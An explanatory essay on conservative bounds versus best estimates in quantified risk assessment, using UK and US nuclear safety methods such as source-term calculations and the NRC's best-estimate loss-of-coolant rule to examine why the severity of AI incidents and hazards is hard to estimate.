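# Conservative bounds and best estimates of hazard and incident severity for AI systems

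## What separates a conservative bound from a best estimate?

An analyst who has to put a number on a harm that nobody can measure directly commonly chooses either a conservative bound or a best estimate. A conservative bound is a value set so that the truth should lie on its safe side. A best estimate is the most accurate value the analyst can find, without deliberate pessimism. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantified risk assessment to the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century. People who assess the risks of AI systems now borrow from it, and they face the same choice with much less data.

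The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for people who write safety cases at UK nuclear sites, gives two doses to a worker for the same example accident, a conservative dose of 60 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) and a best estimate of 15 mSv. Engineers need the conservative dose for design basis analysis, in which they check a plant's protection against a set of faults and must not overlook a serious one. They need the best estimate for probabilistic safety analysis, in which they add up the risk from all the accidents a plant might have. If they use pessimistic figures for some accidents and not others, they can identify the wrong accident as the largest risk. The choice of dose can also affect what engineers do next, because the guide mentions 20 mSv to a worker as a threshold in design basis analysis, and only the conservative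 dose exceeds it.

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In the same accident it was the radioactive material, and in an AI system it might be a dangerous capability. Severity is how large the harm is if it occurs, which for the worker means the dose. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. Risk combines severity and likelihood, a definition from an international safety standard that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. In AI policy, "hazard" can also mean a situation that may lead to harm rather than its source. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to an incident.

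A conservative bound is set high for a dose and low for the load that a wall can carry, because those are the safer directions in which to be wrong. Analysts often use a percentile as the bound, such as the 95th percentile of the dose from an accident, which one such accident in twenty would still exceed. A "worst case" goes further by implying that no credible outcome is worse, and it may be more pessimistic than the uncertainty justifies. The further an estimate or scenario is from the centre of the distribution, the less representative it is of what would usually happen.

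These labels are not always reliable in practice. The Safety Directors Forum defines a conservative result as one that should bound the best estimate on the safe side, so a figure can be conservative in that sense and still too low if the best estimate is badly wrong. Excessive caution seems to be a more common error. One UK licensee routinely calculated a worst case and a best estimate for internal doses (from material breathed in or swallowed), and the two differed by a factor of around 200. Reviewers found so much caution in the assumptions behind the best estimate that they judged it suitably conservative as it stood.

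An analyst may be unsure of a value because it varies or because they know too little about it. Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty "aleatory" and the second "epistemic". The practical difference, as Abrahamsson explains in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2002), is that further study can reduce only the epistemic kind.

The UK guide gives examples of both variability and lack of knowledge. Its example of variability is a set of 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, with a mean alpha activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq), a 90th percentile of 2.0, a 99th percentile of 3.4 and a maximum of 29. More measurements would make those figures more precise without making the consignments any more alike. Its example of lack of knowledge is a store of old waste drums with hardly any records. A sample from one leaking drum contained uranium and no trace of plutonium, but an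 assay monitor gave plutonium readings for every drum, perhaps because it has trouble screening out uranium-238. A gram of plutonium gives roughly the same internal dose as a million grams of uranium, so the estimated dose depends on which element the drums contain. Nobody can easily check that, and an average of the two possibilities would match neither. The Forum advises assuming uranium for the drum that leaked and accepting the plutonium readings for the rest.

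### Mean, median and mode

The Forum points out that "best estimate" may refer to the mean (the sum of the values divided by how many there are), the median (the value with half the others above it and half below) or the mode (the most common value). These coincide in a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution, but real data can be far from symmetrical. Among the waste consignments, the top tenth hold at least 2.0 GBq each, which accounts for at least two-thirds of the overall mean, and the other nine-tenths must average about 0.1 GBq or less.

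Analysts often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the normal bell curve and the quantity itself has a long upper tail. If *m* is the median and σ the standard deviation of the (natural) logarithm, then

- the mode is *m* × exp(−σ²),
- the mean is *m* × exp(σ²/2),
- the 95th percentile is *m* × exp(1.645σ).

Suppose the dose in the accident above follows this pattern, with a median of 15 mSv and a 95th percentile of 60 mSv. Then σ is ln 4 / 1.645, or about 0.84. The table gives the results for this σ and, in a second row, for a much less certain analyst who doubles it.

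| Spread | Mode | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.84 | 7.4 mSv | 15 mSv | 21 mSv | 60 mSv |
| σ = 1.69 | 0.9 mSv | 15 mSv | 62 mSv | 240 mSv |

In the first row, any of the three averages could reasonably be called the best estimate. The mode is the most likely dose, the median is the dose that the actual dose is equally likely to be above or below, and the mean is the average dose over many repetitions. The mean is above the 20 mSv threshold, while the other two are below it. The chance that the dose exceeds 20 mSv is about 37%. The second row is more troubling because the analyst knows less, yet the mode is lower, which makes the dose look safer. The mean is higher, which is why the Forum recommends it to people who write safety cases.

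The mean has its own weakness, since it depends on rare large values that a small sample will usually miss. Ten waste consignments picked at random have a 90% chance of including none from the top 1%. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a related objection about AI, arguing that where losses have a long tail, analysts should look at the tail because good average performance can conceal rare and severe failures. I don't think this conflicts with the Forum's advice, which assumes the analyst has a fair idea of the distribution.

 

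The choice between mean and median also matters for AI harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) treats harm as lognormal, with a 95% range from the median divided by an uncertainty factor to the median multiplied by it. With a factor of ten, the mean is about twice the median.

Reactor analysts use "best estimate" in yet another way, as the name of a whole method. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* describes a method in which the analyst calculates as realistically as possible, then raises the result by the possible error before comparing it with the safety limit. The paper calls "best estimate" "not a very fortunate but generally accepted name" for this method.

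### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Bounds and best estimates are two of several approaches to uncertainty. The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell arranged these approaches in six levels in *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996). The right-hand column below applies each level to the worker's accident, using the lognormal figures from the first row of the table above.

| Level | What the analyst produces | The worker's accident |
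|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, with no number | Radioactive material could reach a worker |
| 1 | A worst case, from worst-case assumptions and without regard to probability | The dose with every assumption at its worst |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound: the worst that one could reasonably expect | 60 mSv |
| 3 | A best estimate, meaning some central value | 15 mSv as a median, 21 mSv as a mean |
| 4 | One risk curve, with variability and lack of knowledge merged | 37% chance of more than 20 mSv, 5% chance of more than 60 mSv |
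| 5 | A family of risk curves, with variability and lack of knowledge kept apart | A separate curve for each amount of material that might be present |

Level 0 is enough when precautions are cheap and the decision is clear, though Abrahamsson thinks few practical decisions fit that description. Level 1 makes sense if people only need to know the largest possible loss. However, someone can always imagine a less likely event that would make the loss even larger.

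Engineers therefore tend to settle on level 2. Fire safety engineers, for example, design public buildings around a set of severe but believable fires. US agencies did the same for cancer risk. According to *Perils of Prudence*, the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines openly aimed at a "plausible upper bound" rather than a best estimate. If one set of assumptions gave a risk of 1 case per 100,000 people and another gave 1 per 10,000, most agencies would use the second even if it were much less likely to be accurate. The plausible lower bound, according to the National Academies, was zero unless direct evidence in humans indicated otherwise, so readers could learn little from the published figure about where the risk probably lay.

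That becomes a defect when someone has to compare risks under a limited budget. A second accident might have a mean dose of 30 mSv and a 95th percentile of 45 mSv. The first accident is worse by upper bound (60 mSv against 45), but the second is worse by mean (30 mSv against 21). Paté-Cornell points out that there is no theoretical reason for the two rankings to agree, and this is the main argument for moving up to level 3 when the task is to set priorities.

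A best estimate alone still doesn't show the spread of possible values. A level 4 analysis shows that spread, and a level 5 analysis also shows how much of it further research might remove. A higher level means a fuller treatment of uncertainty, but not necessarily a safer answer. For example, shielding designed around 15 mSv gives less protection than shielding designed around 60 mSv. Not every decision needs the highest level, and Paté-Cornell accepts that people have long made sound decisions about risk without quantifying uncertainty at all.

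### Why severity is hard to measure for AI

Touzet and colleagues want people making high-stakes decisions about AI to aim for the upper levels. Those levels require a long record of events, or expert judgement good enough to substitute for one, and little of either exists for AI.

Catastrophic AI events have few precedents, and records of less serious ones are incomplete. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these counts, calls them severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. Even a fuller count would not show how severe the incidents were. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count combines the effects of people's readiness to report, the number of people who use AI systems and the rate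 of harm per use. Even the kind of harm can be unclear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children. For 112 of them (8.4%), coders could not assign any category of individual harm based on the reports.

Harm counts drawn from incident reports can be unstable. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries and a harm count of two. For 2025 they found 12 entries and a count between 10,014 and 110,025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases, so nearly all of that count must come from entries that cover many conversations, and the increase does not show that harm grew five-thousandfold in a year. Mengesha and colleagues use such counts as a lower bound, reasoning that true harm cannot be less than recorded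 harm. A conservative bound on severity, however, needs to be an upper bound. They also advise giving no estimate when experts can only offer a range that spans more than two orders of magnitude.

A record of past events is also useful only while the system stays roughly the same. Commercial aviation can set a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie argues that AI alignment cannot support such a target because it lacks base rates, well-defined failure modes and stable dynamics. Developers change their models often, and incidents with an old model may reveal little about its successor. Nor can they estimate risk from the design instead, as the engineers of a power plant might, because they have no complete description of how a trained model works inside.

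The severity of an AI-assisted cyberattack also depends on who attempts it, which target they choose and how well the defenders respond. Attackers learn from their failures. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the first 100 failures in a phishing campaign shape the 101st attempt, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. The model's own contribution is the advantage it gives a determined user beyond what search engines, open documents and ordinary software provide. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds few studies that measure this advantage and criticizes the existing ones, including work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples and missing control conditions.

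Most of the available evidence comes from tests of what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues view a capability score as an input to a risk model that lacks the units of harm and likelihood needed for a decision. The step from score to harm is hard to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most assessments examine a model in isolation, while real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are difficult to measure. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. An analyst who does not know whether a test overestimates or underestimates risk cannot treat its result as a conservative bound or correct it to produce a best estimate.

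## How does a nuclear facility's safety basis set a bound on an accident?

Nuclear analysts rarely have many accidents to count either, but they can measure how much radioactive material a building holds and how much powder gets into the air when somebody drops it. From such measurements they can build up a dose that should be higher than the real one. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014) is a step-by-step method for doing this at processing plants, laboratories and waste stores. (Reactors have their own licensing calculations.)

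The contractor that runs a nuclear facility writes a documented safety analysis. The analysis and the controls derived from it make up the facility's safety basis, which the Department of Energy reviews before it accepts the risk. A contractor must get the Department's approval before using a different method for the analysis.

### From a list of hazards to a few accidents

The analyst begins by listing everything in the facility that could cause harm. For each radioactive or toxic material, the list gives the form, the location and the largest quantity that the facility stores or uses. The analyst can get that quantity from vessel sizes, process flowsheets or past maximum inventories. The analyst leaves out ordinary workplace dangers, such as hot surfaces and falling objects, unless they could set off something worse. For example, the list includes household-voltage wiring if it could start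 a fire among radioactive material.

The analyst then works out what could go wrong with each hazard, and sorts the resulting scenarios into broad classes of severity and likelihood. The U.S. Department of Energy sets these severity thresholds for radiation, in rem (1 rem is 10 mSv):

| Severity | Member of the public, usually at the site boundary | Worker 100 metres from the release |
|---|---|---|
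| High | 25 rem or more | 100 rem or more |
| Moderate | 5 to 25 rem | 25 to 100 rem |
| Low | Under 5 rem | Under 25 rem |

The analyst judges whether the accident could kill or seriously injure workers inside the facility. There is no dose threshold for them because a dose estimate would depend too heavily on where they were standing.

The lowest likelihood class is for accidents expected less than once in a million years. Analysts can drop these if they are caused by man-made events from outside, such as aircraft crashes, but the Department forbids dropping accidents that start with the facility's own operations. A "red oil" explosion (a runaway reaction between solvent and nitric acid) may be very improbable, but it is physically possible, and the Department wants people to look for controls that would prevent it.

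An analyst can leave out an operational accident only by arguing that it isn't plausible. One acceptable argument is that physical laws rule it out even without the facility's safety features. The other is that it would take a long series of unlikely human errors that nobody would have a reason to commit, and that no such series has ever happened at any nonreactor nuclear facility.

A large facility can still have too many scenarios to calculate one by one, so the analyst groups similar accidents that the same controls would deal with and picks the worst of each group as the bounding case. The Department calls this a "representative" accident, meaning the most severe in the group rather than a typical one. It must also create conditions at least as harsh as the others would. Otherwise, a fire door that survives the chosen fire might fail in a smaller but hotter one.

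Analysts who consider only the most severe accidents can miss controls needed for smaller ones. In an example from the Department, a facility could have four different explosions. Three are functionally identical and share a set of controls, so the worst of them can represent all three. The fourth is slightly smaller but has different controls. Its dose is already within the bound, but an analyst who skipped it might never identify the equipment needed to prevent it. The Department therefore requires a separate analysis of it as a "unique" accident.

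### Taking away the safeguards

For each chosen accident, the analyst first calculates the consequences without the safeguards meant to reduce them. In this unmitigated analysis, the analyst assumes that the ventilation filters and sprinklers do nothing and that no operator intervenes. The analyst also disregards rules about behaviour, and so cannot argue that a fire would stay small because the facility limits the combustible material in a room.

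The analysis still has to describe the actual building. If a container would survive a fall, the analyst can assume that its contents stay inside. If the facility has permanent resilient flooring, the analyst has no reason to calculate a drop onto concrete. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014*, last updated in June 2026, contrasts this approach with a "parking lot scenario", in which an accident could act on all the radioactive material in the facility at once.

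Such assumptions are called initial conditions, and the facility has to keep them true. For example, the flooring may become a formal safety feature if the dose would be much higher without it. A limit on the quantity of radioactive material can also be an initial condition, even though it is a rule that people could break. The Department accepts this limit because the quantity defines the accident, but the facility must enforce it as strictly as it would maintain safety equipment.

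Analysts also estimate likelihood conservatively. If an earthquake could start a fire, they assign the fire the same likelihood as the earthquake, without reducing it for the chance that nothing ignites. They normally put an accident caused by human error in the most frequent class, for events expected more than once in a hundred years, unless they can justify a lower one.

### A powder spill, calculated twice

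The amount of harmful material that escapes in an accident is the source term. For airborne radioactive material, analysts usually calculate it as a product of five factors:

source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

- The material at risk is the quantity that the accident could act on.
- The damage ratio is the fraction of it that the accident actually affects.
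- The airborne release fraction is the part of that which gets into the air.
- The respirable fraction is the part of the airborne material fine enough to inhale, commonly particles of up to 10 micrometres.
- The leak path factor is the fraction of this fine material that escapes from the building.

The training slides in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Session III* give the second half of the calculation:

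dose = source term × χ/Q × dose coefficient × breathing rate

Here χ/Q ("chi over Q") describes how concentrated the plume still is when it reaches a person, and the dose coefficient converts the amount of material inhaled into a radiation dose.

Suppose a worker drops a can holding 2 kg of uranium dioxide powder from a bench, and all the powder spills. The material at risk is 2,000 g and the damage ratio is 1. With no credit for the building or its filters, the leak path factor is also 1. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Airborne Release Fractions/Rates and Respirable Fractions for Nonreactor Nuclear Facilities* (1994) compiles release fractions from experiments. Its page headed *Free-Fall Spill with Enhanced Velocity Effects Normal to the Direction of Fall* gives bounding and median values for powder that falls less than 3 metres. The last row of the table applies the Department's standard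 χ/Q for a worker 100 metres away (0.0035 seconds per cubic metre) and its breathing rate (0.00033 cubic metres per second).

| | Bounding | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne release fraction | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Respirable fraction | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Respirable powder released | 1.2 g | 0.3 g |
| Powder inhaled at 100 metres | 1.4 micrograms | 0.35 micrograms |

The dose coefficient is the same in both columns, so the bounding dose is four times the median dose. The UK licensee found a much larger gap, a factor of about 200, between its worst-case and best-estimate doses.

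The bounding respirable fraction is lower than the median one because the two bounding values are used as a pair, the one that gave the most inhalable airborne powder in the experiments. An analyst who took the higher value from each row, 0.002 and 0.5, would get 2 g, more than any measured combination would produce. Multiplying separate worst values in this way is a common reason that estimates are too pessimistic.

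The 0.3 g in the median column is only a rough best estimate, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the product. An analyst would need the underlying measurements to calculate the mean.

A factor of four can change which controls a facility needs. Suppose a more radiotoxic powder gave someone at the site boundary a bounding dose of 60 rem. The median fractions would give 15 rem, which is below the Department's 25 rem guideline for the public. Using the median fractions would likewise bring any bounding dose between 25 and 100 rem below the guideline.

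### Which inputs must be bounding?

The U.S. Department of Energy requires inputs to be technically justified and the overall result to be conservative, but it doesn't require every input to take its worst-case value. It supplies default values for most inputs, and the analyst can use a different value by giving good reasons.

| Input | Default | When another value is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | The largest quantity the accident could act on | An enforced inventory limit can reduce it |
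| Damage ratio | 1 | A standard or a technical argument supports a lower value |
| Airborne and respirable fractions | Bounding values from the handbook | A standard or a technical argument supports different values |
| Leak path factor | 1 in the unmitigated analysis | The later analysis with safeguards can use a conservative calculation |
| χ/Q at the site boundary | 95th percentile for all directions together, or 99.5th by direction | The model can be specific to the site, but the percentile stays |
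| χ/Q at 100 metres | 0.0035 seconds per cubic metre | The facility is unusual, for example because work takes place outdoors |
| Breathing rate | An adult doing light activity | The Department recommends this value but does not strictly require it |

Some inputs are much more pessimistic than others. The analyst assumes the maximum amount of material at risk, weather that is unfavourable but can be expected at the site in a given year, and an ordinary breathing rate. The hypothetical person at the boundary stands where the dose is highest, usually for two hours, and the analyst does not lower the dose estimate to account for the small chance that anyone would be there.

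The Department also forbids some assumptions that would lower the calculated dose. An analyst cannot assume a release so slow that the person breathes only a small part of it, or a combination of time and wind speed that keeps the plume from reaching the person.

The further a value is from its default, the more complete its justification has to be. Using the conservative default is therefore less work, since it needs no justification, while a realistic value may need a study. The Safety Directors Forum calls this conservatism "for convenience" and does not object to it if it does no harm. For example, a safety case is shorter and easier to write if it treats every sealed radioactive source as if it were the strongest one. This becomes a problem when the extra caution later leads to requirements for expensive equipment and nobody remembers that the assumption was only a shortcut. The Forum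 therefore advises authors to label such assumptions when they make them.

### Comparing the dose with 25 rem

The U.S. Department of Energy uses the 25 rem (250 mSv) guideline to decide how much protection a facility must have, but does not consider 25 rem an acceptable dose. It is five times the annual limit for radiation workers and roughly what an average American receives from natural background radiation in a lifetime, though still well below the level that would kill someone quickly.

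If the unmitigated dose to the public is above 25 rem, the facility must have "safety class" controls, the highest grade, which either prevent the accident or bring the dose below that level. Between 5 and 25 rem, the analyst should consider such controls and explain the decision. The Department includes this lower range because the dose calculation is uncertain. If the unmitigated dose to a worker 100 metres away is above 100 rem, the facility needs "safety significant" controls, which are one grade lower.

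An analyst doesn't have to calculate a dose that will clearly be far above 25 rem, because the exact figure won't change whether the accident needs controls. The Department can use the bound to establish that need, but the safety analysis might not show which of two accidents above the guideline is worse, even if their doses are very different. Anyone trying to rank them would face the problem that Paté-Cornell described.

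The Department's first choice of control is to reduce the amount of hazardous material. After that, it prefers equipment to rules, passive equipment to equipment that has to switch on, and preventing an accident to limiting its effects. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the chosen controls working. If a filter stops 99.9% of the powder, for example, the 60 rem dose falls to 0.06 rem. For controls that make an accident less likely, a simple estimate is enough, such as a 1 in 100 chance that a piece of equipment fails when needed.

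Some older facilities have no practical way to get below 25 rem. For these, the Department requires the contractor to set out the remaining risk, the controls it rejected and its plans for improvement. The contractor should also compare the risk from the conservative calculation with the risk from mean or best-estimate inputs for the release and its spread through the air. This comparison helps the official who has to accept the risk see how much of the excess over 25 rem comes from conservative inputs, but it doesn't replace the explanation. The Department considers the detailed comparison unnecessary if the facility has less than five years left to run.

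### What the 2014 revision changed

The U.S. Department of Energy wrote the first version of the method in 1994. It promised a revision in response to Recommendation 2010-1 from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at US defense nuclear sites. The Department told its trainees that the new version turned earlier guidance into requirements, using "shall" to mark what an analyst must do. The new version also clarified how to use the 25 rem guideline, when inputs must be bounding, and what an unmitigated analysis may assume.

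The revision did not automatically apply to facilities that already had an approved analysis, and many kept using the 1994 version. In October 2014 the Secretary of Energy repeated a commitment to compare the analyses of existing defense facilities with the new version and adopt useful improvements. Even so, two facilities could have calculated their bounds under different versions.

The U.S. Department of Energy has been answering analysts' questions since 2015. Some asked whether safety class controls were compulsory for doses between 5 and 25 rem. The Department said they were not, because it expected the revised method to produce more consistent and more conservative doses, which made 25 rem a suitable "bright line". A threshold like this depends heavily on how the dose is calculated, since a best estimate of 24 rem would be a much weaker reason to omit the controls than a conservative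 estimate of the same dose.

Several answers from 2026 deal with what an analyst may assume:

- A rule that people must follow can serve as an initial condition only in limited cases. A limit on radioactive material qualifies and a limit on combustibles does not, although the analyst can rely on a room's non-combustible construction.
- Some shipping containers are so strong that their contents do not count when the Department assigns a facility to a hazard category. The analyst still cannot leave those contents out of an accident calculation without showing that the containers would survive that particular accident.
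- A dose of between 25 and 100 rem to a worker 100 metres away does not require safety significant controls. If the dose is close to 100 rem, however, the Department advises a further look at the uncertainties and the margin.

The answer about containers affects the bound most, because material excluded from the calculation adds nothing to the dose, however pessimistic the other inputs are.

### How the British and chemical rules differ

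The UK nuclear regulator's principles call for conservative rather than worst-case estimates of consequences in design basis analysis. The Safety Directors Forum notes that the word "worst" appears only once in that part of the principles, where it refers to equipment out of service for maintenance, testing or repair.

The British approach leaves more room for argument over how much radioactive material to assume. The Forum accepts that an author might use the mean, the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile or the highest value so far, provided that the whole calculation stays conservative. It notes that using the highest value can be impractical, because the next sample may exceed it and force a recalculation. But a lower value can put the calculated dose below the 20 mSv threshold for design basis analysis. In the Forum's example, a worker's dose is 19 mSv using a lower value and 160 mSv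 using the highest.

The Forum suggests treating the top 1% of containers as a separate bounding case. If the facility can identify them, it can give them extra protection that would be impractical for the rest. If it can't, the analyst can multiply the likelihood of the accident by 1%, since only one container in a hundred is that radioactive. The accident will then often be too unlikely to need design basis analysis. An American analyst could not drop an operational accident on those grounds. The British method is more realistic about rare containers, but it requires enough data to show that they are rare.

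For toxic chemicals, the U.S. Department of Energy lets analysts use the worst-case method that the Environmental Protection Agency developed for its chemical accident rule. Without suitable local weather records, they can assume the Agency's worst-case conditions, a stable atmosphere and a wind of one metre per second, which do little to dilute the gas.

The choice of averaging time is harder. If a cloud of gas takes ten minutes to pass, its average concentration over an hour is only a sixth of its average over those ten minutes. The Agency's worst-case method assumes a ten-minute release of toxic gas, although many of the limits it uses are for an hour's exposure. The Department generally averages over the worst 15 minutes and warns that averaging over 30 or 60 minutes may seriously underestimate the hazard. A shorter averaging time gives a more pessimistic figure, but that figure is useful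 only if it can be compared with the exposure limit. The Department doubts that an average over a minute or two can sensibly be compared with a limit meant for much longer exposures.

### Accidents that the bound does not cover

All of these calculations bound the dose only from accidents that somebody has thought of. Assuming a larger inventory or worse weather raises the calculated dose from those accidents, but doesn't account for accidents left out of the analysis.

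Designing conservatively against one accident can create the risk of another. The Safety Directors Forum describes a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid that designers gave four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected. In operation the tank got too cold, so the operators shut down two of the coils and wrote an instruction for restarting them. Nobody seems to have considered that an idle coil might leak. Radioactive liquid could then have filled the coil and flowed out past the shielding when someone restarted it. A periodic safety review found the problem before anyone received an unusual dose, and the facility withdrew the instruction.

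People can also dismiss an accident too easily. The Forum mentions a safety case author who learned that a facility had had two fires in the previous ten years, argued that the causes had been dealt with, and assumed one fire every 10,000 years from then on. The recorded rate was one every five years, 2,000 times as high. Fixing the causes of those two fires was a reason to expect fewer fires, but it did not address other causes that had not yet started a fire.

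A bound can also fail when an assumed initial condition is false. The U.S. Department of Energy lists a ban on certain packaging materials in waste drums among the rules that help to limit hazardous material. If someone packs a drum with a banned material that reacts with the waste, the drum might heat up and burst on its own. A dose calculated for dropped drums would not necessarily cover that release, even if the arithmetic were correct and every release fraction were bounding, because the analyst assumed a drum without the banned material.

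The bound does not show how severe an event just beyond the limits of the analysis could be. The Forum warns about "cliff-edge" effects, where a small change in conditions causes a much larger change in consequences. For example, a sea wall may hold back the largest wave in the design basis but fail disastrously against a slightly higher one.

The plausibility test excludes deliberate harm. When analysts judge whether a series of human errors could happen, the U.S. Department of Energy asks them to consider many possible motives "short of intent to cause harm". That exclusion may be reasonable for accidents at a guarded site, but it would be a poor rule for AI misuse, where an attacker may carry out a long series of unlikely steps because they lead to harm.

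## Why did reactor licensing begin to accept best-estimate analysis?

The US regulator has moved further from pure bounds in its separate rules for power reactors. It did so for the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the core escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Emergency pumps and tanks must refill the reactor before the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) gets hot enough to fail.

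Operators can't test emergency cooling under accident conditions at a working power station, so they have to calculate how it would perform. Since January 1974 they have had to show that the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding stays below 2,200°F, about 1,200°C. This limit is still in 10 CFR 50.46, which eCFR publishes online as *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The regulation also limits cladding oxidation and hydrogen production, and requires the core to keep a shape that water can cool.

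At first, operators were allowed only one way to do the calculation, set out in Appendix K to the same regulations. Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) say Appendix K has about 40 required and acceptable features. The table lists six of the pessimistic ones from eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

| Part of the calculation | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power | At least 1.02 times the licensed power, unless the operator can justify a smaller allowance for instrument error |
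| Decay heat | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard for a reactor that has been running indefinitely |
| Reaction of hot cladding with steam | The rate from a 1962 equation, with unlimited steam |
| Boiling at the cladding surface | Once efficient boiling stops, it cannot resume while the coolant is still rushing out, even if the calculated conditions would allow it |
| Emergency water | In some pipe breaks, water injected during the early part of the accident never reaches the core |
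| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |

The analyst must also study a range of breaks, up to one that severs the largest pipe. Some parts of Appendix K are not bounds. For example, formulas for heat transfer after efficient boiling stops only have to predict no more cooling than the average in the experimental data.

### What the experiments found

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was a small working reactor that engineers built to put through such accidents. In May 1979 they ran it at 37 megawatts and opened valves to imitate a complete break of a main inlet pipe. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) gave a peak cladding temperature of 914 K (641°C), about five seconds after the break. Water then rewetted the whole core while coolant was still escaping, which Appendix K does not let an analyst assume.

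Several groups had calculated the peak cladding temperature for the same test. Four calculations were between 50 and 120 K too high, and one was about 5 K too low. The calculation with WREM, a set of codes for licensing work, was about 575 K too high. It predicted a peak near 1,490 K, just above the licensing limit of 1,478 K, although the real cladding stayed more than 560 K below that limit.

In a later and harsher test the peak was 1,078 K, according to the NRC, still 400 K below the limit. Tests like these were part of a much larger programme, which NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis* summarizes with 736 references. ("ECCS" is the emergency core cooling system and "LOCA" the loss-of-coolant accident.)

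LOFT was far smaller than a commercial reactor, and one critic of the proposed rule change objected that there were not yet full-scale data on how much emergency water bypasses the core. The Commission replied in the Federal Register (1988) that one full-scale test had already shown more margin than expected from the small-scale tests. It added that operators would have to allow for any remaining uncertainty about scale in their analyses.

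### The 1988 rule

The NRC had started to accept some realistic models in 1983, but operators still had to include the features that Appendix K required. In September 1988 the NRC removed that requirement. An operator could now use a realistic model throughout if it compared the model with experiments, estimated the uncertainty in the result and showed a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC considered the 95th percentile sufficient. Engineers call this method best estimate plus uncertainty.

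NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) explains how to do a best-estimate analysis. Each model of a physical process should predict the mean of the experimental data rather than a bound on them. If a model omits something, the analyst should normally count the omission as uncertainty instead of adding a deliberate bias. The total uncertainty also has to cover the initial state of the plant, the behaviour of the fuel and the use of small experiments to predict how a large reactor will behave.

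Suppose a realistic calculation gives a mean peak cladding temperature of 1,600°F, with a standard deviation of 150°F and a normal distribution. The 95th percentile is then about 1,847°F. The NRC suggests adding two standard deviations to the mean, which gives 1,900°F, to allow for doubt about the shape of the distribution. The operator compares this upper value, not the mean, with the 2,200°F limit.

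The staff chose 95% mainly because it was already standard practice in similar calculations, so the figure doesn't come from any analysis of how much risk is acceptable. Commissioner Asselstine had asked whether the rule should require a further, explicit degree of conservatism. The Commission decided against it because added conservatism would defeat the purpose of a realistic calculation.

Best-estimate analysis is still partly conservative. The analyst assumes a single failure of safety equipment and evaluates the worst break. The analyst can also keep inputs at conservative bounds if that is simpler, and can use a conservative model if its effect is small or if only an upper bound is known. But the analyst no longer has to combine conditions that could not occur together, such as the uneven power of new fuel with the decay heat of old fuel.

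### A known error that the Commission left in place

Research had also shown that one formula in Appendix K, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, could predict too much cooling and so understate the danger. The Commission removed it from the list of acceptable formulas but let operators keep using it in already approved models, because comparisons with realistic codes showed that those models were still very conservative overall.

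That permission ends if an operator changes its model in a way that lowers the calculated peak by 50°F or more. The condition is sensible, since the excess caution elsewhere was the only reason to tolerate the error. It also shows that, with prescribed pessimistic assumptions, a result can be safe overall without anyone being sure which parts of the calculation make it safe.

For the same reason, the Commission requires operators to report errors in both directions. An operator must add up the sizes of its errors and changes, without letting a rise cancel a fall, and report within 30 days if the total exceeds 50°F. Two errors of 40°F in opposite directions would barely affect the result, but they add up to 80°F and would suggest that the model was unreliable.

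### What operators gained

Pessimistic loss-of-coolant calculations were restricting how some plants could operate. Westinghouse indicated that these calculations limited most of its 47 operating reactors. A lower calculated temperature would let an operator run the hottest part of the core harder or, at some plants, raise total power by up to about 5% before other hardware became the limit. The Federal Register notice estimated that a 5% increase would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant in replacement energy over time. Other plants might save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs.

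One commenter argued that the change was illegal because it rested only on cost savings, and that large conservatisms did no harm. The Commission disagreed on both points, saying that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty shrinks and that effort devoted to an unnecessary margin could instead improve safety elsewhere. The staff complained that Appendix K diverted people to analyses with "assumptions known to be nonphysical".

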